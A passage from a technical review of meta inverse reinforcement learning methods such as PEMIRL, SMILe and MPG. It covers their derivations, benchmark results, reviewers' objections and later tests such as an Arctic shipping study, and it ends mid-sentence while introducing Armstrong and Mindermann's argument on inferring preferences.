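∇_θ L_info = E[log q(m | τ) · (Σₜ ∇_θ f(sₜ, aₜ, m) − E_τ′ Σₜ ∇_θ f(s′ₜ, a′ₜ, m))],

where τ and τ′ are runs of the policy with the same code. With an optimal policy, the sample estimate is unbiased.

The expression in parentheses is the gradient of log p_θ(τ | m), and its second part comes from Z(m). The update raises the reward of runs from which q can recognise the code, and lowers the reward of the others. For example, suppose that under the code for "kitchen" half of the runs end in the kitchen, where q gives this code a probability of 0.9, and half in the bedroom, where q gives it 0.1. If the reward is one number per room, the gradient is

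½ × log 0.9 × ½ + ½ × log 0.1 × (−½) = +0.55

for the kitchen and −0.55 for the bedroom. Under this code, the kitchen becomes more attractive and the bedroom less so.

Neither lemma holds exactly during training. The policy improves only a little in each round, so it lags behind the reward. The distribution p(m) is also unknown, so the algorithm picks demonstrations and samples their codes from q. The sampled codes follow p(m) only once the reward and q are both correct. The derivation therefore describes the end point of training but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

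### Meta-training and meta-testing

One round of meta-training goes as follows.

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations from the unsorted collection.
2. Sample a code from q for each demonstration in the first batch.
3. Run the policy in the simulator with these codes, keeping the code fixed during each run.
4. Update q to give a higher probability to the code behind each run.
5. Update the reward with the gradient from Lemma 2.
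6. Update the reward again as AIRL's discriminator, so that D is high on the second batch, with the codes that q infers for it, and low on the policy's runs.
7. Improve the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The printed algorithm trains the policy on log D alone, which is not the reward that Lemma 1 requires.

Yu and colleagues pretrain the inference network together with an imitation policy that has to reproduce each demonstration from its code, so the codes carry some information before adversarial training begins. They also add a small imitation term to the policy's objective, with a weight of 0.01, which speeds up training. As Fu and colleagues did for AIRL, they train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

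Given one demonstration of a new task, q infers a code m̂. One can then either run the trained policy directly with m̂, which is policy generalisation, or train a new policy with TRPO on the reward for m̂, which is reward adaptation. The reward network and the network for q stay fixed in both cases.

To make the reward usable under new dynamics, Yu and colleagues adopt AIRL's split into a reward and a shaping potential:

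f(s, a, s′, m) = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m).

For a fixed code, this is the form that Fu and colleagues analysed, and the guarantee has the same conditions: the true reward must depend only on the state, and the dynamics must be deterministic and decomposable. A new policy can in principle train on r alone or on all of f, as long as r has not absorbed any of the old dynamics. The shaping terms in f use the state that the agent reaches under the new dynamics, so they still cancel along a trajectory.

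### Running the trained policy on new tasks

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated control problems. In a maze, a point mass has to get round a barrier to a goal. A robot arm called Sweeper sweeps an object to a target position, and a Sawyer robot pushes a mug to its target. Each of these three problems has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, which differ in the position of the goal. In the fourth, a four-legged ant has to walk forwards or backwards, depending on the demonstration.

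They compared PEMIRL with two imitation methods that also infer a code from one demonstration. Meta-IL trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds the adversarial training of *InfoGAIL*. The third baseline is AIRL without a code, trained on demonstrations from all the tasks together. The table gives the average true return over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer |
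|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| AIRL without a code | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Random policy | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

PEMIRL clearly outperforms the imitation methods only on Sweeper. Meta-IL does slightly better in the maze, Meta-InfoGAIL does slightly better on the ant, and all three are within one point of each other on the Sawyer robot. AIRL without a code does much worse than PEMIRL everywhere, so the code is essential when the goal is hidden. But imitation works about as well as PEMIRL when the environment stays the same, so these results do not show a general benefit from learning a reward.

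### Changing the environment after the demonstration

In the next experiments, Yu and colleagues changed the dynamics after the demonstration but kept the goal of each task the same. They moved the barrier in the maze from the left to the right, which blocked the route the policies had learned. For the ant, they shortened and disabled the two front legs, as Fu and colleagues had done with a single task.

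| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| *Running the trained policy* | | |
| Meta-IL | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| *Training a new policy on the learned reward* | | |
| AIRL without a code | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| *Expert* | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The most informative comparison is between PEMIRL's own trained policy, which scores −28.93 in the changed maze, and a new policy trained on its reward, which scores −9.04. Both use one demonstration and the same inference network, so the reward must contain information about the goal that the old policy could not use. In videos on Yu and colleagues' project page, the Meta-IL policy gets stuck at the moved barrier, while the policy trained on PEMIRL's reward goes round it to the goal.

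On the disabled ant, the new policy earns 46% of the expert's return. In the single-task experiment by Fu and colleagues, AIRL reached 41% of the return from training on the true reward. PEMIRL therefore handles two walking directions about as well as AIRL handled one, but its return is still much lower than with training on the true reward.

The other methods in this comparison had little chance of success. Meta-InfoGAIL learns a discriminator rather than a real reward function, and if training goes ideally, the discriminator ends up outputting 1/2 everywhere, which gives a new policy nothing to learn from. AIRL without a task code learns an average over all the tasks. A reviewer of the paper by Yu and colleagues said that none of the baselines was properly equipped for the changed environments, but accepted that there was little choice if PEMIRL was the first meta-IRL method to go beyond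 small tabular problems.

Ordinary AIRL trained only on the one new demonstration would have been a useful additional baseline, because it would have shown how much PEMIRL gains from the other tasks. This baseline might have done well on the ant, since Ni and colleagues later recovered a reusable reward for a running cheetah from one demonstration without any meta-training.

Another reviewer objected that the imitation methods were trained on only one version of the dynamics. If the barrier's position had varied during training, a policy conditioned on a task code might have learned to handle a moved barrier without any reward. The published experiments do not test this. They show that a reward can still work after a change not seen in training, but not that it would outperform an imitation policy trained on varied environments.

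### How new are the test tasks?

The ant has only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, and both appear in training, so the inference network only has to identify which direction a demonstration shows. One reviewer concluded that the experiment requires no generalisation to new tasks. It is still a valid test of new dynamics, since the ant's legs worked normally during training.

The maze does use new goals, and the learned reward identifies them. But with 100 training goals in a small maze, a test goal is probably close to several of them, so q can interpolate between them. The same reviewer expected this in the other goal-reaching problems too. These results therefore support one-shot inference for new tasks in a densely sampled family, which is easier than learning a new kind of task.

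All the tests use a single demonstration, so they also don't show whether a second or third would improve the inferred reward, which the reviewer had asked about. This matters in the house, where the first path to the kitchen might be ambiguous and a second path from another room might resolve the ambiguity.

### What the ablations add

The reviewer also doubted that L_info was necessary. If the codes are informative, a discriminator that uses them can separate expert from policy more easily, so ordinary adversarial training should already make the reward depend on m. In the published paper's test of this, which uses the maze with the moved barrier, the return is −14.13 with L_info and −39.24 without it.

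This is a large effect, but its cause is unclear. In the printed algorithm, L_info is the only term that trains q after initialisation, so removing it affects the inference network as well as the reward. The ablation does not test the reviewer's suggestion of sending the discriminator's gradients through q instead. The result without L_info is also about ten points worse than AIRL without a code in the main experiment. One would expect similar results if the reward had only stopped depending on m.

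The scores reported for the full method, PEMIRL, are also inconsistent. It scores −14.13 in the ablation and −9.04 in the main experiment, although both use the maze with the moved barrier. The standard deviations are only 1.21 and 1.09, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the paper offers no other explanation. PEMIRL closes 84% of the gap between the best imitation policy and the expert based on the main score, or 62% based on the ablation score. Either score is well ahead of the baselines.

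Other ablations vary the length of the code. The tasks have three underlying dimensions, but a code of one number gives the best return, −10.58, compared with −14.13 for three numbers and −15.41 for five. An engineer therefore doesn't need to know the number of underlying dimensions in advance, at least in this maze.

Yu and colleagues also added random movements with a standard deviation of 1 cm to each step in a 60 × 100 cm maze. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58. The method thus tolerates small disturbances that violate the assumption of Lemma 1. Noise this small rarely creates gambles in which the trajectory formula is badly wrong, so the test provides little evidence about environments with serious risks.

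### One demonstration, millions of steps

PEMIRL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but a new policy still needs extensive training after the reward is inferred. This training takes 5.4 million simulator steps in the changed maze and 18 million on the disabled ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million when training on the true reward. Most of the steps are therefore due to reinforcement learning itself, and using the inferred reward adds 35% in the maze and 20% on the ant. At ten steps per second, a physical robot would need 150 hours of practice for the maze and about three weeks for the ant.

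Meta-training adds about 32 million steps in the maze (about two hours on one graphics processor) and 13.8 million on the ant (about 40 hours). This is worthwhile if many new tasks follow, but may not be for just one. Liu and Zhang's 2026 comparison used a fixed training budget, and they attribute PEMIRL's average success rate of 11.0% to the amount of meta-training it needs. Tran and colleagues left such methods out of their experiments because the methods require a simulator. They also note that the methods lack guarantees for a finite number of demonstrations.

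### Codes for large populations

PEMIRL infers the reward of one agent acting alone. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends it to large populations whose members affect each other, such as taxi drivers looking for passengers. Modelling every interaction separately would be infeasible, so in a mean field game each agent responds only to the mean field μ, the share of the population in each state.

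The reward is now r(s, a, μ, m). The demonstrations come from an equilibrium, where the policy maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus given the mean field μ, and μ results from everyone following that policy. Each value of the task code m defines a separate game in which all agents have the same reward, so the existing theory of equilibria still applies. It also means drivers with different codes do not compete with each other in the model, though real drivers looking for the same passengers do.

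The objective has the same behaviour and code conditions as PEMIRL. The new difficulty is that the mean field and the policy depend on each other. Chen and colleagues avoid solving for both by estimating the mean field from the demonstrations. For each code and time step, they count how many demonstrated trajectories are in each state, weighting each trajectory by q(m | τ). The printed formula omits a division by the code's frequency, so with two equally common codes, each estimated population would add up to one half instead of one.

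The first experiments simulated the spread of a virus, the spread of malware, and companies' investments in product quality. The method recovered policies close to the experts'. Two earlier methods without task codes deviated much more, as expected when a single reward has to fit several tasks.

Chen and colleagues then used a month of New York taxi records from part of Queens and divided the area into a 10 × 10 grid. They allowed two codes for drivers' preferences and simulated ten hours in five-minute steps. Compared with the optimal policy of an earlier economic model, the learned policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3% to 3.4%, depending on the price limit, and served 0.4% to 0.7% fewer passengers. At the lowest price limit, the gain was 2.8%, or about 13 cents per ride.

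The profit figures come from a context-dependent profit function that Chen and colleagues model with a neural network, not from drivers who tried the policy. The earlier economic model was at a disadvantage because it was not optimising that function. The experiments show that codes can separate mixed demonstrations in a population, but they do not test few-shot inference for a new task, because every preference they include was also in training.

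### A test on Arctic shipping

Later researchers have built on PEMIRL's design more often than they have tested whether the code is needed. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, uses context-based meta-IRL as its base algorithm and lets the dynamics and starting states also depend on the task. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) tested the code on 3,186 recorded voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, using a map of 14,206 hexagonal cells.

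The experiment compared a linear reward shared by all ships, a neural reward shared by all ships (AIRL), and PEMIRL with a code for each ship. Apart from the code, AIRL and PEMIRL had the same architecture and training budget. The test ships did not appear in training, and PEMIRL inferred each ship's code from three of its voyages. The table gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to a ship's actual next move, and how often a new policy trained on the learned reward reached its destination.

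| Reward | Probability of the actual move | Destinations reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (random valid moves) | 15% | 9% |
| Linear, shared | 17% | 18% |
| AIRL, shared | 23% | 59% |
| PEMIRL, one code per ship | 20% | 59% |

The AIRL result shows that PEMIRL's improvement over the linear reward comes from the neural network, and that adding codes makes predictions worse. Comparing PEMIRL with only the linear reward would have suggested that codes help.

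The codes did influence the reward, since changing only the code altered it 60% as much as changing the state and action did. But a linear model could predict much of the ships' registry data from the codes (R² = 0.63), and the shared reward already had these data as inputs. L_info favours codes that can be inferred from trajectories, even if they repeat information already in the state. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues removed the registry data from the state, AIRL still did better than PEMIRL.

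This is consistent with the results in the maze, where a demonstration is the only source of information about the hidden goal. In the Arctic study, every model was given the ship's destination, so a code could add only information about the habits of a particular ship. Behaviour differed mostly between routes rather than between ships. Ships did differ in speed, but the models chose only directions.

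A synthetic experiment gives more reason to doubt PEMIRL. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues created two groups of ships that preferred different compass directions, a difference the state did not reveal. Knowing a ship's group would have raised the likelihood of each move by about 14%. PEMIRL's codes did not separate the groups, and a classifier that predicted the group from the code was right only half of the time. However, the experiment used a single random seed and ten test ships.

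The information term was also unstable because its gradient included the total reward of a trajectory, which could grow without limit. To stabilize training, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues capped this total, reduced the term's weight to 0.01 and delayed the training of q, among other changes. These changes may have weakened the codes. In the synthetic experiment, raising the weight to 0.1 improved PEMIRL's predictions, though they remained worse than AIRL's.

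They therefore also ran the original code by Yu and colleagues without these changes. It assigned a typical probability of 28% to the actual move, the best result of any reward-learning method in the study. But its objective includes the imitation term, and simply copying actions did equally well. New policies trained on its reward reached 35% of destinations on average, but results varied widely between the three seeds, and with one seed the policies did no better than random moves.

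## Discriminators that read the demonstrations

PEMIRL trains its inference network with an information term, which Vaidheeswaran and colleagues struggled to keep stable on the Arctic data. One of PEMIRL's reviewers had suggested training that network through the discriminator instead, as *SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) does. SMILe's discriminator receives a state-action pair with one or more demonstrations of a task, and estimates the probability that the pair came from that task's expert.

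### Training the encoder

An encoder network converts the demonstrations into a vector C, which does not depend on their order. The discriminator D(s, a, C) and the policy π(a | s, C) both take C as an input.

1. Draw several training tasks and some demonstrations of each. Run the policy in each task's environment with the matching C, and add the trajectory to that task's replay buffer, a store of past runs.
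2. Train the discriminator and the encoder together, so that D is high on pairs from a task's demonstrations and low on pairs from its buffer.
3. Train the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), using transitions from the buffers and leaving the encoder fixed.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate several times before the next step runs. On a new task, the encoder computes C from the demonstrations and the trained policy takes C as input, with no further training.

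*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* shows that if the discriminator is ideal, the reward is log(ρ_E / ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit a state-action pair. Suppose the policy ignores C, and half of its runs end in the kitchen and half in the bedroom. If the demonstration is a trip to the kitchen, the expert always ends there, so the reward for ending in the kitchen is log(1 / 0.5), about 0.69, and the reward for ending in the bedroom is very negative. The policy can therefore improve by using C, so SMILe needs no information term. However, unlike PEMIRL, SMILe requires demonstrations sorted by task.

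The policy could also train an encoder, but that encoder would have to learn from the reward alone what matters in a demonstration, whereas the discriminator compares expert and policy data directly. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that reusing the discriminator's encoder in the policy made training stable, and it also avoids training a second encoder.

The replay buffers reduce the number of new runs. AIRL collects new trajectories after every policy update, so covering 50 tasks would take at least 50 new runs per update. SMILe reuses old runs and trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from old data. This introduces a bias, because the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. Suppose the expert and the current policy both spend 10% of their time in the kitchen doorway, but half of the buffer comes from earlier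 policies that never got there. The mixture's share is 5%, so the doorway gets a reward of 0.69 instead of zero. Ghasemipour and colleagues also leave out the weights that would correct the policy's objective for old data, and say that this did not hurt performance.

### Demonstrations without actions

The state-only version of SMILe can learn from demonstrations that don't include actions, such as a ceiling camera's recording of where a robot went without the commands a person gave it. Its discriminator, D(s, s′, C), takes a state and the next state instead of a state and an action. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to choose actions that produce the same transitions as the expert's. Behavioural cloning cannot use these demonstrations because it needs the expert's actions as training targets.

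In a deterministic world, two consecutive states usually reveal which action connected them, so little information is lost. This fits the experiments, where the two versions of SMILe performed about equally well.

### Running at a given speed

The first experiment uses the simulated cheetah. Each task is to run at a target speed, which the policy has to infer from one to four demonstrations. The 31 training speeds range from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the 30 test speeds lie halfway between them.

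The main baseline, meta-behavioural cloning (Meta-BC), trains the same kind of encoder and policy to copy the expert's actions. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer considered this baseline rather weak. The published paper also includes Meta-DAgger, which repeatedly runs the learner's policy and has the expert supply the right action for each state the policy reaches. The table gives the average difference between the target speed and the actual speed on the test tasks, so lower is better.

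| Demonstrations per training task | SMILe | SMILe, states only | Meta-BC | Meta-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, every 20th step | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.931 | – |
| 16, every 20th step | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.643 | – |
| 64, every 20th step | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.468 | – |
| 64, complete | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.340 | 0.082 |

With four demonstrations, Meta-BC does worse than a policy that always runs at 1.5, which would have an average error of 0.75. SMILe makes a smaller error with four demonstrations that include only every 20th step than Meta-BC does with 64 complete ones. An episode has 1,000 steps, so SMILe uses 200 state-action pairs per task, while Meta-BC uses 64,000, or 320 times as many. Meta-DAgger does better than both, but it needs the expert to be available throughout training.

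Much of this gap comes from a known weakness of cloning, which trains the policy only in states the expert visited. A small mistake takes the policy to a slightly different state, where it is more likely to make another. SMILe also trains the policy in the states it reaches itself, and rewards it for returning to those the expert visits. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether AIRL's advantage over cloning instead comes from its use of the reverse KL divergence. They built a version of AIRL that uses the forward KL divergence and concluded that matching the expert's states contributes most to the advantage.

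The test speeds are not very new, because each is only 0.05 from a training speed. A policy that picked the nearest training speed and held it exactly would beat every result in the table. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for tests outside the training range.

### Ants and altered walkers

In the second experiment, an ant has to walk to a point on a circle of radius 2. The 16 test targets again lie between the 32 training targets, and the policy receives one demonstration. With 4, 16 or 64 demonstrations per training task, SMILe came close to most of the test targets. Meta-DAgger did about as well, but Meta-BC barely approached most of them.

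The third experiment varies the dynamics of a two-legged walker. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained on 50 versions and tested on 25 others, with one demonstration from each test version. The discriminator receives no description of the dynamics, so any information about them has to come from the demonstration. Since some versions are harder than others, the table gives a relative score, where 0 means doing as well as a policy trained on the ordinary walker and 1 means doing as well as an expert trained on that version.

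| Method | Return | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| SMILe | 3,106.6 | 0.71 |
| SMILe, states only | 3,159.3 | 0.74 |
| Meta-DAgger | 2,404.1 | 0.28 |
| Meta-BC | 1,289.9 | −0.40 |

Here SMILe beats even the method that can consult the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that small errors in copying actions make the walker fall over, while matching the expert's states directly encourages it to stay upright. One demonstration clearly helped, because a policy trained only on the ordinary walker would score 0. However, the demonstration always came from the same version of the walker that the policy then controlled, so the experiment does not test what happens if the dynamics change after the demonstration, as they do in PEMIRL's maze.

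Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested whether a policy can combine several demonstrations, which PEMIRL's tests did not. The ant receives two vectors of four numbers each, one from each side of a hidden boundary, and must walk to one of two targets depending on which side the first vector comes from. Its only information about the boundary comes from one to eight demonstrations. SMILe chose the right target in 68% of episodes and Meta-BC in 50%, which is no better than guessing. Meta-DAgger reached the right target in 67% of episodes and neither target in 14%. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested comparing these figures with those of a simple linear classifier trained on the same examples. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of SMILe's error comes from the small number of examples.

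*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later compared SMILe and PEMIRL with a method that learns reusable skills and when to switch between them. The tasks had several stages, such as a kitchen task in which a robot had to complete four subtasks, like moving a kettle, in the right order. The skill-based method did better on all four problems, with the largest gains on the ant and kitchen problems. But these algorithms received the correct task code at test time, so the comparison measures how well they carry out long tasks, not how well they infer a task from a demonstration.

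### Why the reward may not be reusable

SMILe, which a NeurIPS reviewer summed up as "AIRL with conditioning", lacks the separate score f that AIRL's discriminator contains. That score still carries information when training ends and D is 1/2 everywhere. SMILe's only reward is the log ratio of frequencies, which is zero everywhere once the policy matches the expert. Before then, the reward depends on which policies filled the buffer. Ni and colleagues call such rewards non-stationary and say they are no use for training a new policy from scratch. Ghasemipour and colleagues accept that "imitation learning" would be a more accurate name for adversarial methods that recover only a policy, and their experiments measure only how well SMILe's policy behaves.

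A method can match distributions and still learn a reusable reward. Ni and colleagues' f-IRL adjusts a reward network until its optimal policy visits states as often as the expert does. A new policy can then optimise the resulting fixed reward. On the ant with two disabled legs, a new policy trained on this reward earned 141.1, slightly more than AIRL's 130.3.

Even a fixed reward can fail when the dynamics change, because matching the expert's state-action distribution in one environment does not rule out a shaped reward. Besides their three-state example, Fu and colleagues showed this on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. When AIRL's reward could depend on both states and actions, it learned the expert's advantage, which is a heavily shaped reward. Under new transition probabilities, a policy trained on this reward did only slightly better than random choices.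 When the reward could depend only on states, AIRL recovered the true reward, which led to optimal behaviour.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the expert's behaviour would change if the reward changed in a given direction. If the behaviour would change only a little, estimating the reward in that direction takes many demonstrations, and if it would not change at all, as with shaping, no number of demonstrations in that environment is enough. The inferred reward transfers to a new environment only if behaviour there depends mainly on the parts of the reward that the demonstrations determine.

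Cao and colleagues proved their remedy, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, under the assumption that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that stricter conditions are needed when the learner has only demonstrations. It also gives a condition under which a reward learned in one environment transfers to environments with slightly different dynamics.

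Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to request the next demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then picks the environment that should add the most missing information. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the household robot, a person would have to demonstrate the same errand with the furniture in different positions. SMILe's training tasks do not provide this kind of data, except perhaps in the walker experiment, where the dynamics vary but the goal is always to walk.

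### Practising only the new task

SMILe and PEMIRL, like MandRIL, need access to the training environments as well as the recorded demonstrations. The walker experiment required 50 simulators with different dynamics, and the policy had to run in them throughout training. Doing the same with physical robots would mean building or modifying 50 of them. A robot's owner may have recordings of errands in other people's homes but only be able to let it practise in their own.

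Liu and Zhang designed Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL (MPG) for this situation. It uses a few demonstrations of the new task, many demonstrations of related tasks, and practice in the new task's environment alone. Like SMILe, it has a discriminator that takes a demonstration as input. The discriminator d(τ, s, a) estimates whether the pair (s, a) is expert behaviour for the task shown in trajectory τ. It learns from three kinds of examples:

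- **Same task:** τ and (s, a) come from demonstrations of the same task, so d should be high.
- **Different tasks:** τ and (s, a) come from demonstrations of different tasks, so d should be low.
- **Policy:** (s, a) comes from the policy's own practice, so d should be low.

Written as an ordinary classification loss, this is

L = −E_same[log d] − E_different[log(1 − d)] − E_policy[log(1 − d)].

Liu and Zhang's printed formula has log(1 − d) for the same task and log d for the other two, all with plus signs. Minimising it also pushes d in the right directions, but it has no lower bound. For pairs that could belong to either class, minimising it pushes d to 0 or 1 rather than to a probability in between.

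The examples from different tasks make the other environments unnecessary. In SMILe, the discriminator learns what is wrong in a training task by comparing the expert with a policy that practises in that task. In MPG, a recorded trip to the bedroom serves as a negative example for a trip to the kitchen. All recorded trips are competent, so the discriminator learns to recognise clumsy behaviour, such as driving into a wall, from the policy examples instead. The baseline DVD, which trains a discriminator on demonstrations alone and then keeps it fixed, had an average success rate of 14.6%. Liu and Zhang attribute this to policies that exploited errors in the reward.

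### A measure of distance to the expert

With only a few demonstrations, the robot will often be in places where the discriminator gives a low score in every direction. MPG therefore adds a proximity function p(s), which estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Despite its name, p is 0 at expert states and grows with distance. It is the solution to a constrained problem: make p as large as possible on average over the states from practice, subject to

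- p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ for every recorded transition, and
- p(s) = 0 for every expert state.

The constant ζ is the cost of one step, 0.001 in the experiments.

Suppose practice has produced the chain A → B → C → E, and E appears in a demonstration. Then p(E) = 0, so p(C) can be at most 0.001, p(B) at most 0.002 and p(A) at most 0.003. Maximising p pushes each value up to its limit, so p is 0.001 times the number of steps on the shortest recorded route to E. If the robot later finds a shortcut from A to C, the limit for p(A) falls to 0.002.

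The policy's reward combines both parts:

R = d(sₜ, aₜ) + λ[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)], with λ = 100.

Before the robot finds the shortcut, each step forward along the chain earns 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 from the proximity term, and each step back loses 0.1. After it finds the shortcut, going from A to C earns 0.1, while going from A to B earns nothing because both are two steps from E. If a robot drops a block and never picks it up again, it has no recorded route back. Only the cap of 1 then limits p for that state, so the drop can bring a large penalty. Liu and Zhang suspect that this helps with stacking blocks, where dropping one too early is hard to correct.

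Without discounting, the proximity term is potential-based shaping with Φ = −λp, so a detour that returns to its starting point earns nothing from it in total. With a discount factor γ below 1, the term also includes a penalty of λ(1 − γ)p(sₜ₊₁) at each step, which discourages the robot from staying far from expert states.

In practice, MPG replaces the constraints with penalties, with a fixed weight of 100 for the constraint on transitions. This may be too weak for long routes. Raising p by the same amount in every state before a given transition violates only the constraint on that transition. On a chain where practice visits each state equally often, the gain outweighs the penalty once more than 100 states precede the transition, and p then jumps towards its cap. MPG shortens the routes by treating states from practice as expert states when the discriminator's score exceeds 0.8 or 0.9.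 This also extends the few demonstrations, but if the discriminator wrongly gave a state a high score, the robot would have a wrong place to return to.

### Results on nine tasks

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. They varied the starting positions and, in the robot-arm tasks, the positions of the table and distracting objects. The learner had between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the new task and 200 of each related task. The maze and block stacking each had three related tasks, and the robot arm had ten. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

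| Task | MPG | PEMIRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.1 | 15.4 | 96.0 (goal proximity) |
| Block stacking | 61.6 | 0.7 | 25.9 (GAIL) |
| Open drawer | 94.1 | 34.2 | 66.4 (transformer cloning) |
| Lock door | 57.6 | 15.4 | 52.0 (demonstration-conditioned cloning) |
| Unlock door | 78.6 | 7.1 | 61.4 (demonstration-conditioned cloning) |
| Slide plate back | 63.9 | 13.3 | 35.5 (GAIL) |
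| Open door | 97.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 (GAIL) |
| Pull lever | 93.2 | 5.9 | 52.2 (GAIL) |
| Press button behind wall | 90.5 | 2.5 | 69.0 (demonstration-conditioned cloning) |

MPG averages 81.2%, compared with 40.7% for demonstration-conditioned cloning, the baseline with the highest average. Cloning trains a policy to copy actions, with a demonstration as an extra input, and never learns a reward. Some differences on single tasks are uncertain. For locking a door, the 95% confidence intervals are 57.6 ± 31.8 for MPG and 52.0 ± 16.7 for cloning. For opening a drawer or a door, MPG's interval is entirely above the best baseline's.

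### Was the test fair to PEMIRL?

PEMIRL averaged 11.0%, the lowest of all the methods, even though only it had access to the other tasks' environments. Liu and Zhang gave it a fixed training budget and attribute the result to how much training meta-training requires. PEMIRL had to divide its budget among many tasks, while MPG could use all of its practice on the target task.

The experiment put PEMIRL at a disadvantage in other ways. The other methods started from a policy pretrained to copy the demonstrations, and continued to use an imitation loss. Liu and Zhang left this out for PEMIRL, arguing that cloning cannot pretrain a policy that depends on an inferred code. But Yu and colleagues had pretrained their inference network together with an imitation policy, so some form of pretraining was possible. PEMIRL also assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics, but the dynamics differ between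 the robot-arm tasks.

Liu and Zhang made some adjustments in PEMIRL's favour. They doubled the width of its networks and made sure it got enough training on the target task. They also removed one task, picking an object out of a hole, because training on it often made the simulation unstable. Methods that need only recordings could still use that task.

The 11.0% result is good evidence that PEMIRL is a poor choice for someone with one new task and a limited budget. It is little evidence of how well PEMIRL infers rewards after full meta-training, because the target task was in its training set and it never had to infer the reward for a new task. The comparison does not include SMILe, whose replay buffers might have made better use of the same budget.

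### How much data MPG needs

On the door-locking task, MPG's success rate rose as Liu and Zhang increased the number of target demonstrations from 5 to 25. Five demonstrations were enough for an 80% success rate on button pressing. Success rates on block stacking and plate sliding stopped improving at around 60%, so a better reward or a better reinforcement learning algorithm may help more on those tasks than further demonstrations.

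With 200 target demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% over five tasks, while a group of simpler methods (cloning, GAIL and SQIL) averaged 70%. The gap is much smaller than with few demonstrations, which is expected if the related tasks mainly supply missing information. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for expert transitions and 0 for all others, and in this test its tasks were easier because only the object's position varied.

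In block stacking, performance improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not from four to eight. In lever pulling, the number made almost no difference. A handful of related tasks can therefore be enough, although each one in these tests had 200 demonstrations.

Liu and Zhang also tested the method with parts removed, and found that the discriminator and the proximity function worked better together than either did alone. Without the demonstrations of related tasks, MPG did about as well in most environments as it did with the proximity function alone, so the discriminator's contribution depends almost entirely on what it learns from other tasks.

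MPG's reward has the same limitation as SMILe's. It is trained alongside the policy, and Liu and Zhang say it cannot train a new policy from scratch. They also say the practice phase needs a fairly large number of samples. This phase must be repeated for every new task, whereas a policy from SMILe or PEMIRL can attempt a new task as soon as it has a demonstration.

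## Learning the map from behaviour to reward with labelled examples

All the methods so far treat the demonstrator as competent. The maximum-entropy model allows for mistakes, but only random ones, and it assumes that mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. People also repeat the same mistakes. Suppose everyone who steers the household robot underestimates how far it slides, so that it hits the door frame on most trips. Maximum-entropy IRL would infer that hitting the frame is rewarding. Recordings of other errands would not correct this, because the robot hits door frames in those too.

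In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the demonstrator is competent. They collect behaviour from tasks whose rewards are known and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. If the robot hits the door frame in every training task and the labels give this a low reward, the network can learn that hitting the frame is a mistake.

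### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A demonstrator's goals and mistakes cannot be inferred together from behaviour without labels, although doing so would save the work of labelling. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. An observer who knew someone's behaviour perfectly therefore still could not rule out any reward.

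A preference for simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both R and p. Applying p to R gives π, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several useless explanations of a trip to the kitchen are almost that simple:

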